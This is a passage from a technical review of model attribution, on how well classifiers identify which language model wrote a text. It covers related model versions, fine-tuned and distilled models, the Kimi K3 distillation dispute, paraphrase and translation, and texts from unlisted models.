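Sun and colleagues tested four of Alibaba's post-trained Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion weights. Their neural classifier identified the right model for 59.8% of answers, compared with 25% by chance. The same method had scored 96.3% on four assistant models from different developers. A bigger gap in size didn't always make two models easier to tell apart. The classifier scored 77.0% on the 7 and 14 billion models but 63.1% on the 14 and 32 billion models, although the larger model in each pair is about twice the size of the smaller.

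Modarres and colleagues ran similar tests on pairs of models from eight families, using logistic regression and all four of their feature types. The six Llama pairs scored between 61.4% and 72.1%, and pairs from other families between 62.3% and 94.4%. Chance is 50% in each case:

| Pair | What differs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Size | 61.4% |
| Qwen3 8B and 14B | Size | 62.3% |
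| Llama 3.1 70B and 3.3 70B | Version | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | Version and size | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Size | 79.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 | Version and size | 82.9% |
| Mistral Small 3 and 3.2 | Version | 94.4% |

The two Mistral models were the easiest pair to tell apart, even though they have the same number of weights and nearly the same name. A shared family name is therefore an unreliable sign that two models write similar text.

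The Llama scores are weak once chance is taken into account. The same features reached 81.4% among eight families, where chance is 12.5%, but 61.4% on two sizes of Llama, where chance is 50%. By Fano's inequality, the first score means that an answer carries at least 1.8 bits of information about its family, while the second shows only that it carries at least 0.04 bits about size.

This weakness comes partly from the method, which missed some of the evidence. When Modarres and colleagues subtracted the average embedding for each prompt, which requires answers from both models, accuracy rose from 66.4% to 73.3% in telling Llama 3.1 70B from Llama 3.3 70B, and from 82.9% to 92.9% on the Claude pair.

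An investigator with many texts from one source can still tell closely related models apart. If a classifier is right for 61.4% of each model's answers and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 answers would identify the right model about 99% of the time.

### Adapted copies of one model

Companies often adapt an existing model to their needs instead of building a new one. Modarres and colleagues imitated this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They used LoRA to train each on 1,200 math problems from one of two collections, then varied the strength of the correction that LoRA adds to the weights:

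W_α = W₀ + αΔW.

W₀ stands for the original weights and ΔW for the learned correction. The strength α ran from 0 (the original model) through seven steps to 1 (the fully adapted model). All these copies answered the same open-ended prompts as the models in the main experiments.

As α increased, the copies became easier to tell from the original. A classifier using word and character n-grams scored 60.2% for Llama and 70.5% for Qwen on this task, averaged over all strengths and both collections. It scored only 51.5% for Llama and 56.5% for Qwen at telling each copy from the next weaker one.

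Small differences between neighboring copies can add up to a noticeable one. The total variation distance between the first and last copies can reach, but not exceed, the sum of the distances between neighbors. If the best possible classifier scored 52% on each neighboring pair, each of the seven steps would have a distance of 0.04. The original and the fully adapted model could then be up to 0.28 apart, and the best classifier could tell them apart with up to 64% accuracy.

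In tests of commercial services, a classifier might respond to the provider's software instead of the model. These experiments used the same software and generation settings throughout, so the change in weights alone must have altered the text. The prompts weren't math problems, so brief training on math had changed how the models wrote about other subjects.

### New versions of a familiar family

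A classifier that names only a model's family must recognize members it wasn't trained on, though it doesn't need to tell members apart. MAABench tests this by training on the oldest of four versions in each family and testing on the other three. For example, a classifier trained on texts from GPT-5 must label texts from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 as GPT.

Ko and colleagues also tested new types of writing, patent abstracts and forum questions, for which they worded the instructions differently. Chance is 20% throughout:

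| Method | Familiar texts | New types of writing | New versions | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 99.7% | 98.0% | 84.3% | 74.3% |
| Sun and colleagues' classifier | 99.6% | 95.0% | 72.0% | 65.3% |
| DeTeCtive | 99.5% | 94.7% | 70.6% | 63.3% |
| OTBDetector | 99.5% | 94.9% | 70.2% | 63.5% |
| Sniffer | 76.0% | 64.5% | 52.0% | 47.6% |

Classifiers' accuracy fell far more on new versions of models than on new types of writing. Sun and colleagues' classifier, the best of the earlier methods on new versions, made more than sixty times as many errors on them as on familiar ones. ATLAS, which adapts a language model to each model family, made about half as many errors on new versions as the next-best method.

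A change in model size alone can reduce a classifier's accuracy much less than a new release does. In one OpenTuringBench task, the test texts come from versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with about 70 billion weights, instead of the much smaller versions used in training. ATLAS's accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.7%. Developers usually train the different sizes in a release in similar ways, whereas a new release may use new data and a new approach to post-training.

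On MAABench, accuracy fell more the further the tested version was from the training version. ATLAS outperformed OTBDetector on every new version except the latest GPT model, where the two were within 1.5 percentage points of each other.

Training on more text from old versions makes classifiers more accurate on new versions but doesn't eliminate their errors. Increasing the training set from 1,000 texts per family to about 30,000 raised ATLAS's accuracy on new versions from 80.1% to 84.4% in one run. Sun and colleagues' classifier rose from 60.0% to 71.0%, which is still below ATLAS's accuracy with 1,000 texts per family.

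ATLAS also tended to mistake other models' texts for Claude's. It attributed 32.5% of the newer Gemini texts and 13.7% of the newer GPT texts to Claude, while recognizing more than 92% of Claude's own. Since each family had the same number of test texts, at most 68% of the texts labeled "Claude" can have been Claude's. When the texts were also of new types, the figure was at most 57%. Someone who relied on the 99.7% score would trust that label far too much.

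A classifier's accuracy therefore needs checking whenever a developer releases a new model, and separately for each family. The check takes only a sample of the new model's text, which can then be added to the training data. The sample may not have to be large, because 1,000 texts per family were enough for most of the trained methods to score above 95% on familiar versions, but Ko and colleagues did not test updating a classifier this way. The older texts should stay in the training data because people will still come across text from older models.

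### How a model inherits another's habits

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

The student picks up the teacher's habits because it is trained to predict the teacher's text. For each token in that text, the student receives a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave that token. If the teacher starts 60% of its answers with "Certainly", the student's average penalty for the first word is lowest when it also gives "Certainly" a probability of 60%. The student is therefore trained to copy the teacher's phrasing as well as its knowledge, even if the developer wants only the knowledge.

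Sun and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same collection of dialogues generated by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%.

They then did the reverse, training two copies of one base model, Qwen2.5 7B, one on answers from the post-trained Llama and the other on answers from the post-trained Gemma. A classifier told the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy, almost as well as it told their teachers apart (99.9%). The copies started out identical, so their training texts must have caused nearly all of this difference.

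A student doesn't become indistinguishable from its teacher. Modarres and colleagues compared three distilled models with their teachers:

| Teacher | Student | Accuracy (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 Minitron 4B | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 2B | 77.9% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | Mistral NeMo Minitron 8B | 99.6% |

The Llama student was easier to tell from its teacher than any two ordinary Llama models were from each other. For the Mistral pair, a classifier using only length, layout, punctuation and repetition reached 99.3% accuracy, so that student must differ from its teacher in some obvious way.

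These results fit with those on inherited habits. A student can be more like its teacher than like any other model and still have habits of its own. If a classifier's candidate set includes the teacher but not the student, the classifier will probably attribute the student's texts to the teacher. If the set includes both, the classifier may easily tell their texts apart.

### Tracing a student to its teacher

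A classifier might therefore help show which model another one learned from. Sun and colleagues tried a simple version of this with their five chat models and Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a large amount of machine-written text. They left each of the six models out of the training data in turn and recorded how the classifier labeled that model's answers. When they left out Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. It also attributed most of Claude's and Gemini's answers to ChatGPT when those models were left out.

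The test always finds a closest match on the list, even if no model learned from another. It also can't determine which model learned from the other, because a teacher also resembles its student. The test attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4 when the researchers left ChatGPT off the list, and 76.0% of DeepSeek's when they left off DeepSeek.

Ko and colleagues first checked their method on students whose teachers were known. They trained ATLAS on texts from GPT, Claude and Gemini, and replaced its usual token-by-token score with one that measures how much each family's additions improve the prediction of a text:

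dₖ = sₖ − s₀.

Here sₖ is the average log probability per token with the additions for family k, and s₀ is the same average for the plain language model without any additions. Some additions improve the prediction of almost any text, so Ko and colleagues adjust for this:

zₖ = (dₖ − μₖ) / σₖ,

where μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of dₖ on texts by Mistral and Llama models. They attribute each text to the family with the highest zₖ. Suppose the GPT additions improve a text by 0.10 and the Claude additions by 0.12. If the usual improvement is 0.02 for GPT and 0.08 for Claude, both with a standard deviation of 0.04, then z is 2 for GPT and 1 for Claude, and the text goes to GPT.

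They tried this on six public models whose creators had named the teacher. The last column gives the rejection rate, the share of texts that none of the three sets of additions predicted better than the plain model did:

| Student's starting model | Teacher | To GPT | To Claude | To Gemini | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | GPT-5.2 | 93.6% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5 | 87.3% | 11.9% | 0.8% | 30.2% |
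| Qwen3.5 27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8% | 92.9% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Claude Opus | 23.0% | 76.4% | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.4% | 10.6% | 76.0% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6% | 6.1% | 63.3% | 1.5% |

The most common label was right for all six models, which would happen by chance about once in 729 tries. Two of the six were versions of Qwen3 8B, one trained on GPT's output and the other on Gemini's, and each version's texts were mostly attributed to the model that had taught it. The method was therefore detecting the teacher and not just the starting model.

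The conditions were favorable, though. The three possible teachers were the only labels available, and at least four of the students had learned from the same model version that produced ATLAS's training texts. ATLAS does much worse on texts from other versions. A commercial developer might also use a mixture of teachers, or continue training in ways that weaken the inherited habits.

### Kimi K3 and the reports of distillation

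Attribution has become relevant to a dispute between American and Chinese AI companies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said MiniMax collected 13 million, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000.

In July, the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale for its new model, Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China rejected the accusation and said that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Researchers said that evidence of distillation was lacking, and some pointed to Kimi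 K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. WDEZ reported that Anthropic linked the largest to Alibaba.

Desai and colleagues later found that general-purpose models often mistake texts by these companies' models for Claude's or GPT's. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and by GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, to Claude. They attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and two recent MiniMax models to GPT.

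Ko and colleagues used ATLAS to compare several of these companies' models with GPT, Claude and Gemini. They treat the results as resemblances and don't assume that any of the models was a product of distillation. The table sets both studies beside the public claims about who learned from whom, including a US government advisory and testimony by Elon Musk that Desai and colleagues cite:

| Developer | Alleged or admitted teacher | Closest family by ATLAS | Family named by general-purpose models |
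|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Claude | Kimi K2.6: Claude (85%) | Kimi K3: Claude |
| Zhipu | Claude | GLM-5.2: Claude (85%) | GLM-5.3: Claude |
| MiniMax | Claude and GPT-5 | M2.7 Turbo: Claude (94%); M3: GPT (56%) | M3 and M3.1 Flash: GPT |
| DeepSeek | Claude | V4-Pro: GPT (91%) | Not reported |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Not tested | Qwen3.8 Max: GPT |
| xAI | OpenAI's models, "partly" | Grok 4.7: GPT (92%) | Grok 4.7: GPT |

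Anthropic's claims about Moonshot, Zhipu and xAI are consistent with the style of those companies' models. This agreement is informative because Anthropic identified the companies by internet addresses, account data and technical infrastructure, not by their models' style. Its records concern who collected Claude's answers, while a model's style is evidence of what text it was trained on. Outsiders can test the models' style, but they can't inspect Anthropic's records.

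The match is weaker for other companies. Anthropic linked its largest case to Alibaba, yet the texts of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max look more like GPT's than Claude's, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro also resembles GPT. The accusations could still be true, because a model could learn to program from Claude's answers without learning to write news articles like Claude. According to Anthropic, the campaigns described in February were aimed mainly at coding, reasoning and tool use, whereas both studies examined prose such as news and stories.

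Style also can't show whether Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 specifically, as alleged. The general-purpose models rarely name the exact version of a recent model, even when Claude wrote the text. Anthropic does say that one of its distillation cases involved a Fable model.

### Other explanations for a resemblance

A program might label a Kimi K3 text "Claude" only because Kimi K3 is not an answer it can give. For Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, ATLAS attributed 85% of texts to Claude, but it could choose only among GPT, Claude and Gemini. Claude Fable 5.2, which could give any answer, named Moonshot for 77% of the Kimi K2.6 texts that Desai and colleagues showed it.

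Even with a free choice, a model may default to a familiar laboratory. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon attributed 88% and 93% of the texts by the still older Kimi K2 to Claude, but their explanations mentioned few traits typical of Claude. They cited many more when judging texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. All three of the stronger judges noted the dry wit they associate with Claude, and Argon noted the same spaces around dashes. Desai and colleagues also compared word and punctuation frequencies separately and found that the newer models had shifted towards Claude, even after removing the effect of the dense style common to recent models. Familiarity is therefore unlikely to explain why the judges attributed these two models' texts to Claude, though it may well explain many other misattributions.

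The low rejection rates in Ko and colleagues' experiment don't rule out a forced choice, because they may just mean that a text resembles the output of recent, capable assistants. The rate was at most 1.5% for each of the 12 commercial and open models without a known teacher. It was 68% and 75% for two comparison models, Falcon3 7B and Granite 3.0 8B, which have no reported link to the three families but are also older and smaller than most of the others. A model that had certainly learned from GPT had a rejection rate of 30%, far above that of any of the 12, which supports the view that low rejection may not show a link to a family.

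Models released at about the same time may also resemble each other because their developers use similar post-training methods. In the test of new versions, ATLAS attributed about a third of the newer Gemini texts to Claude, but this does not prove that Google distilled Claude. The Claude version in the training data was more recent than those of the other families, so ATLAS may have partly learned to associate features of newer models' writing with Claude. The same bias could have inflated the figures for Kimi and GLM.

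Shared web data is harder to rule out. Web pages now contain a great deal of text by ChatGPT and Claude, and a developer who collects those pages trains on it without querying either model. The experiments on inherited habits apply equally to such text, since the student's penalty doesn't depend on how the developer obtained it. But shared web data alone would probably make models of the same period drift in much the same direction, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came to resemble Claude, while Grok 4.7 and Qwen3.8 Max resemble GPT. Differences in how developers select web pages could produce some of this split, but training on different teachers explains it more simply.

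The resemblance is therefore good evidence that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 learned from text by Claude or a model much like it, but we can infer little from it about how their developers got the text. Anthropic reports that some labs bought records of conversations from resellers, so a developer can train on Claude's answers without querying Claude itself.

Anthropic also says that some labs secretly passed their own users' requests to Claude. Claude itself may therefore have written an answer collected from such a service. The label "Claude" would then be correct, but it would not be evidence about the lab's own model. Ko and colleagues mostly avoided this risk by using models that they ran themselves or that an outside company, DeepInfra, hosted.

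## Short, edited, translated and tightly constrained texts

Most of the accuracies reported so far were measured on texts exactly as the model wrote them. In an investigation, the text may be only a few sentences long, or someone may have run it through a paraphrasing tool or a translator.

Shortening, editing, translating or tightly constraining a text can destroy evidence of which model wrote it, or merely make the text unfamiliar to the classifier. As with the tests that deleted words or formatting, researchers can separate these two effects only by retraining the classifier on similarly changed texts.

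### Length and instructions

In Sun and colleagues' tests, accuracy began to level off at 256 tokens, or roughly 190 English words. A text needn't be longer than that to be easy to attribute, since the trained methods scored nearly perfectly on MAABench with texts of 90 to 220 words.

Modarres and colleagues tested shorter passages under much harsher conditions. They had a language model paraphrase every answer, then cropped both ends and removed formatting, punctuation and capitals. They took passages of 50 to 400 words from answers of at least 400 words, so the same answers appeared at every length. The classifier picked the right model out of eight about 22% of the time when given 50 words from the beginning or middle of an answer, compared with 12.5% by chance. It scored about 27% with 50 words from the end and about 50% with the full answer.

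The end of an answer was the most informative part at every length, whereas Sun and colleagues found that the first token alone identified about half the chat models' answers. The results may differ because paraphrasing and cropping would have removed most stock openings such as "Certainly!". The evidence near the end may come from broader habits, such as closing with a recap or advice.

In Sun and colleagues' tests, asking the models to stay within 100 words lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 96.3% to 93.0%, and asking for plain text lowered it to 91.4%. The drops were probably small because the models still chose what to say and how to phrase it.

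Giving a model a role to play may not hide its identity either. To test new types of writing, Ko and colleagues told the models to write as a patent specialist or as a member of an online question-and-answer community. The trained methods still identified the right model family for 95% to 98% of the texts, although their training data included neither the roles nor the types of writing.

### Paraphrase, translation and summary

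Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite the answers in three ways. They trained a new classifier on each set of rewritten texts:

| Text | Five chat models | Four assistant models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.8% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |
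| Chance | 20% | 25% | 25% |

The 97.8% for the original chat answers is slightly higher than the 97.1% in the main experiment.

Translation replaced nearly all the English wording, yet the classifier's accuracy on the chat models fell by only six points. Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning matters more than exact word choice. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because a translation can also preserve an answer's length, its headings and lists, and the order of its points. Modarres and colleagues found that such features survive paraphrasing. A classifier using only length, layout, punctuation and repetition scored 52.4% on the original answers and 48.1% after a full paraphrase.

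Summarizing a text in one paragraph removes most of the layout and much of the detail, leaving mainly the choice of content as evidence of which model wrote it. From these summaries, a classifier identifies which of five models wrote the original with 58.1% accuracy, nearly three times the chance level. By Fano's inequality, a summary must carry at least 0.5 of the 2.32 bits needed to identify the model. The models therefore differ in what they say, but these differences alone are much weaker evidence of the source than the full text.

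Modarres and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini to paraphrase answers. They combined this with the cropping and removal of formatting, punctuation and capitals described above:

| Wording | Nothing else removed | Ends, formatting, punctuation and capitals removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% | 67.0% |
| About a third of sentences paraphrased | 77.9% | 61.5% |
| Everything paraphrased | 71.9% | 55.9% |

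Paraphrasing everything lowered the classification score by 9.5 points, and removing the surface features lowered it by 14.4. Doing both lowered it by 25.5 points, slightly more than the sum of the two losses, so the wording and the surface features must each have partly compensated for the loss of the other.

Paraphrasing itself accounts for only about three of the 35.5 points between the two studies' attribution scores after rewriting, which were 91.4% and 55.9%. A gap of 16.4 points existed before any rewriting. Sun and colleagues had fewer candidates, a stronger classifier and far more training data. Another 16.0 points come from removing the surface features, which Sun and colleagues didn't do after paraphrasing.

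Retraining probably doesn't explain the gap. Modarres and colleagues recalculated all their features for each version of the text, which implies that they trained on rewritten answers too, though they don't say so. Their classifier also missed some of the remaining evidence, since subtracting the average embedding for each prompt raised accuracy on the most heavily altered texts to 59.4%.

Closely related models become almost impossible to tell apart after this treatment. For Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, accuracy fell from 62.1% to 54.7%, where chance is 50%.

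In both studies, GPT-4o mini rewrote the training texts as well as the test texts. An investigator often won't know which tool someone used, and a person may have edited the text by hand. The scores of about 91% therefore overestimate how well a classifier would do on a type of rewriting that wasn't in its training data.

Ko and colleagues trained classifiers on OpenTuringBench news articles by seven open models, then tested them, without retraining, on articles that each model had written and then rewritten itself. ATLAS fell from 99.8% on ordinary articles to 98.8% on rewritten ones, DeTeCtive from 99.8% to 89.0%, and Sun and colleagues' classifier from 89.9% to 79.5%. This type of rewriting is easy for a classifier to handle because the same model wrote and rewrote each article. If a different model does the rewriting, it adds its own patterns, and a classifier may identify the rewriter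 instead of the original model.

### Tasks that leave the model little choice

Modarres and colleagues tested five types of task with 40 prompts each, after training on three other collections of prompts. The last column shows the accuracy of embeddings after subtracting the average for each prompt:

| Task | Ordinary classifier | Average answer subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Argument or advice | 95.3% | 93.8% |
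| Creative writing | 87.8% | 92.2% |
| Explanation | 84.7% | 86.6% |
| Combining four supplied notes | 39.4% | 53.1% |
| Rewriting a supplied passage | 35.9% | 48.8% |

Suppose a model has to rewrite the sentence "The bridge closed on 3 May after inspectors found cracks in two cables." Any competent model will keep the bridge, the date, the inspectors and the cables, so it can choose little more than the wording, such as "closed" or "shut". A model advising someone on changing jobs also chooses which risks to mention, in what order, and with which examples.

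A word is evidence only if the candidate models had different probabilities of writing it. In the earlier example of two models and an average of 0.02 nats of evidence per word, a 250-word text gave a 6% error rate. If a supplied passage determines four-fifths of those words and the rest are as informative as before, only 50 words provide evidence, and the error rate rises to 24%.

Shared content also makes the remaining differences harder to find. Subtracting the average answer raised accuracy by about 13 points on the two constrained tasks, but by less than five on the others. The ordinary classifier therefore scored low on the constrained tasks partly because it missed some of the differences between models. Even with the subtraction, accuracy was more than 30 points lower on these tasks than on explanations, which suggests that the models' answers to them really were more alike.

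The averages combine very different results for different models. On answers that combined notes, the classifier recognized all of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 15% of GPT-4.1's. On rewrites, it recognized 75% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 12.5% of GPT-4.1's. These figures don't show how often the classifier wrongly attributed other models' answers to Claude, so they don't establish that a "Claude" label is reliable on such tasks.

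Attribution is also difficult when a model revises or continues a person's writing. In another OpenTuringBench task, which used such texts, the four earlier trained methods named the right model for only 27% to 32% of them and ATLAS for 42%, compared with 14% by chance. Some of the words may have come from the person, and the classifiers had trained only on articles that the models wrote themselves.

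MAABench's prompts leave most of the content up to the models, which may help explain why these short, plain texts are easy to attribute.

### Unfamiliar subjects and types of writing

When Modarres and colleagues tested a classifier on a collection of prompts it hadn't trained on, its average accuracy fell from 81.4% to 75.5%. On the most heavily rewritten texts, it fell from 55.9% to 51.1%. Unfamiliar prompts lowered accuracy by five or six points, far less than heavy rewriting did.

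Accuracy on the collection with the five types of task was 68.6%, one of the lowest scores, because the rewriting and note-combining tasks brought it down. Accuracy on the other three tasks averaged 89.3%, although their prompts were just as new to the classifier.

Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on each of four prompt collections and tested it on all four. The choice of test collection mattered more than the choice of training collection. Whichever collection they had trained on, the classifiers were at least 97.2% accurate on answers to prompts from Cosmopedia, a collection designed for generating synthetic text. On answers to prompts from LMSYS-Chat, which contains real users' requests, accuracy never exceeded 91.8%, even for the classifier trained on that collection. Some types of request therefore seem to produce less distinctive answers.

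Classifiers can have more trouble with new types of writing when their training texts are few or too similar. The trained methods got their high scores on MAABench's patent abstracts and forum questions after training on about 30,000 texts per family. With 1,000 per family, ATLAS still scored 96.4%, but DeTeCtive, DA-MTL and Sun and colleagues' classifier fell to between 82% and 84%.

On OpenTuringBench, Ko and colleagues trained the methods only on news and tested them on essays. ATLAS scored 95.7%, while the other four trained methods scored between 41.1% and 62.2%. The lower-scoring methods may have relied on patterns that appear only in the models' news writing. MAABench's training data includes four types of writing, which makes such patterns less useful.

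Generation settings can also affect accuracy. When Ko and colleagues tested the same classifiers on news that the models had written at higher temperatures than the classifiers' training texts, DeTeCtive's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 84.4% and ATLAS's fell to 89.7%. Temperature itself leaves only a weak trace in a text, but changing it can still make a model's writing unfamiliar to a classifier.

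### Whole books

Long texts give a classifier more evidence, but it still needs varied training data. Shetty and colleagues tested this with GhostWriteBench, a set of 325 books written by ten models. Each model planned a book and then wrote it in segments, using its outline, a running summary and the end of the previous segment. The researchers removed 1,500 tokens from both ends of each book, where a title or other label might reveal the source.

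The researchers held back different genres for testing for each model. This exposes classifiers that have learned to associate a model with a genre. If all the training books written by one model were histories, a classifier could do well on familiar genres by attributing every history to that model, but it would mislabel histories written by other models.

Their own method, TRACE, measures how the predictability of the text changes from one token to the next. GPT-2 reads the book and calculates its uncertainty about each token:

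e = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over every possible next token and p is its probability. If two tokens are equally likely, e is 0.69, and if ten are, it is 2.30. TRACE plots each pair of neighboring values as a point and smooths the points into a map. It then attributes the book to the model with the most similar map among the training books.

In each split of the data, five models had 10 to 35 training books each and the other five had only three to five. The table gives average F1 scores:

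| Method | Many books, familiar genres | Many books, new genres | Few books, familiar genres | Few books, new genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character and grammar counts | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| BERT | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| DeTeCtive | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| TRACE | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

Simple counts did best on new genres when there were enough training books, but every method did much worse with only a few, even though each book averaged about 49,000 words. Three books contain hundreds of passages, but these share the same few plots and sets of characters, so a classifier can easily learn the content of the stories instead of their author's habits. The imbalance in the training data may also have biased classifiers toward the models with more books.

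The version of TRACE in the table, which compares the slopes of two maps, had the highest scores with few books, but they varied considerably between the three random splits. TRACE also needs long texts. Its versions based on uncertainty reached their full accuracy only at about 10,000 tokens, far more than a typical chat answer contains.

### Other languages

Classifiers can also tell models apart in languages other than English. Modarres and colleagues translated their prompts into Persian and Mandarin Chinese and had the same eight models answer in those languages. A classifier trained and tested in the same language scored 86.4% in Persian and 83.6% in Chinese, slightly above the 81.4% in English. Once the answers were paraphrased and the surface features removed, it scored 66.5% in Persian and 67.3% in Chinese, compared with 55.9% in English.

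A classifier trained in one language did much worse in another. The researchers left out word and character counts, which are of little use across different scripts, and tested all six combinations of training and test language. Accuracy averaged 33.4%, ranging from 19.7% for a classifier trained on Persian and tested on English to 39.0% for one trained on English and tested on Chinese.

Much of what carried over between languages was layout. Paraphrasing the answers left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 33.9%, while removing the formatting from cropped answers lowered it from 31.9% to 25.0%. But subtracting the average answer to each prompt raised accuracy on the original texts to 53.0%, so each model also had other habits that persisted across languages and that the ordinary classifier missed.

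Sun and colleagues' classifier had trained on Chinese translations, so its 91.8% on such translations is consistent with these results. Modarres and colleagues also cite *MultiGhostBench* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a multilingual benchmark of long machine-written texts, as evidence that attribution doesn't always transfer reliably between languages. An investigator trying to attribute a Persian text should therefore collect Persian samples from the candidate models.

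### Judging whether a text is attributable

The following table applies when the source model is among the candidates and the candidates come from different developers. The ranges come from tests with different numbers of candidates and amounts of training data, so they are only a rough guide.

| Text | Prospects | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 words of free writing of a familiar type | Good, often above 90% | Thousands of varied training texts per model |
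| About 50 words, heavily rewritten | Poor, 22–27% with eight candidates | More texts from the same source |
| Paraphrased or translated by a known tool | Fair to good, 72–92% | Running the training texts through the same tool |
| Summarized by a known tool | Weak, about 58% with five candidates | Finding the original |
| A rewrite or combination of supplied sources | Weak, 36–39% with eight candidates | The candidates' own answers to the same task |
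| Human text that a model revised or continued | Weak, 27–42% with seven candidates | Training on similar mixed texts |
| A new type of writing | Uncertain, 41–98% | Training on several types of writing |
| A different language from the training texts | Weak, 20–39% with eight candidates | Training texts in the right language |

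## Unknown models and verdicts on a single text

An investigator with a suspicious text usually can't be sure that the model that wrote it is on the classifier's list. If it isn't, a classifier built for closed tests will still attribute the text to one of its candidates, often with a high probability.

### Why the stated probability gives no warning

The formula that turns scores into probabilities makes them add up to 100% across the candidates, which leaves nothing for an unlisted model. It also uses only the differences between scores. In this invented example, a higher score means that a text fits a candidate's writing better:

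| | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 96% |
| Text 2 | −5 | −9 | −9 | 96% |

Text 1 fits model A well. Text 2 fits none of the three models, but A is the closest match by the same margin. The 96% is the probability that A wrote the text, assuming one of the three did.

Neural networks can become more confident as their input becomes less like their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for a common type of network. Once the input is far enough from the training data, the network's scores change at a constant rate as the input moves further away. If the gap between two scores is 2, the higher one gets a probability of 88%. Three times as far out, the gap may be 6 and the probability 99.8%. The proof doesn't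 show how often this happens with text, since it concerns inputs far from the training data and an unlisted chat model probably writes much like the listed ones.

### Rejecting uncertain texts

The simplest remedy is to name a model only if the classifier gives it a probability above a threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) reports that networks tended to give their predictions higher probabilities on inputs they classified correctly than on unfamiliar ones, which supports using a threshold. But unfamiliar inputs can still pass it, since a classifier of handwritten digits gave its prediction a 91% probability when the input was random noise.

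A higher threshold rejects more texts by unlisted models, but also more texts that the classifier would have attributed correctly. *AdaptPrint* (2026) reports this trade-off for a system that identifies models by sending them questions.

In *MultiGhostBench*, Greco, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested thresholds on machine-written books in six languages. They left each of five models out of the training data in turn and checked whether classifiers rejected its books. Each method had to use the same threshold throughout, because an investigator wouldn't know in advance which books came from an unlisted model. With 10 to 30 training books per model, n-gram counts handled the missing model best in five of the six languages. A neural network, XLM-RoBERTa, did worse in three languages with this many books than with only a few. Greco and colleagues suggest it had become overconfident.

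The result also depends on which model is missing. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* describes a similar test with seven models that wrote about financial risk. Between 77% and 99% of the time, the classifier ranked a text by the missing model as less familiar than a text by a listed one. Guessing would give 50%.

Models related to those on a classifier's list may be the hardest to reject. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) found that, for image generators, a threshold that accepted 95% of images from known generators also accepted many from adapted versions of those generators. Most Midjourney 6 images passed when Midjourney 7 was on the list. Such errors matter mainly when the label names an exact model rather than a family.

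Some of these errors would remain at any threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that such methods measure whether an input looks unusual to the classifier, not whether it came from a new source. A classifier trained to separate GPT from Claude can ignore every trait their texts share. If an unlisted model's texts differ from theirs only in those traits, the new texts will look familiar to the classifier.

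Conformal prediction, a more elaborate method, keeps every plausible label for a text. Researchers use held-back texts to set the cutoff so that the correct label is kept at least, say, 95% of the time. They then accept a verdict only if exactly one label is left. In the financial-risk experiment, the method gave a single wrong label to only 0.3% of paraphrased texts. But when another model had rewritten the texts in the style of company filings, it gave a single label to 55% of them and a single wrong label to 41%, so about three in four of its verdicts were wrong. The 95% guarantee covers only texts like those used to set the cutoff.

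### An "unknown" class and a neutral model

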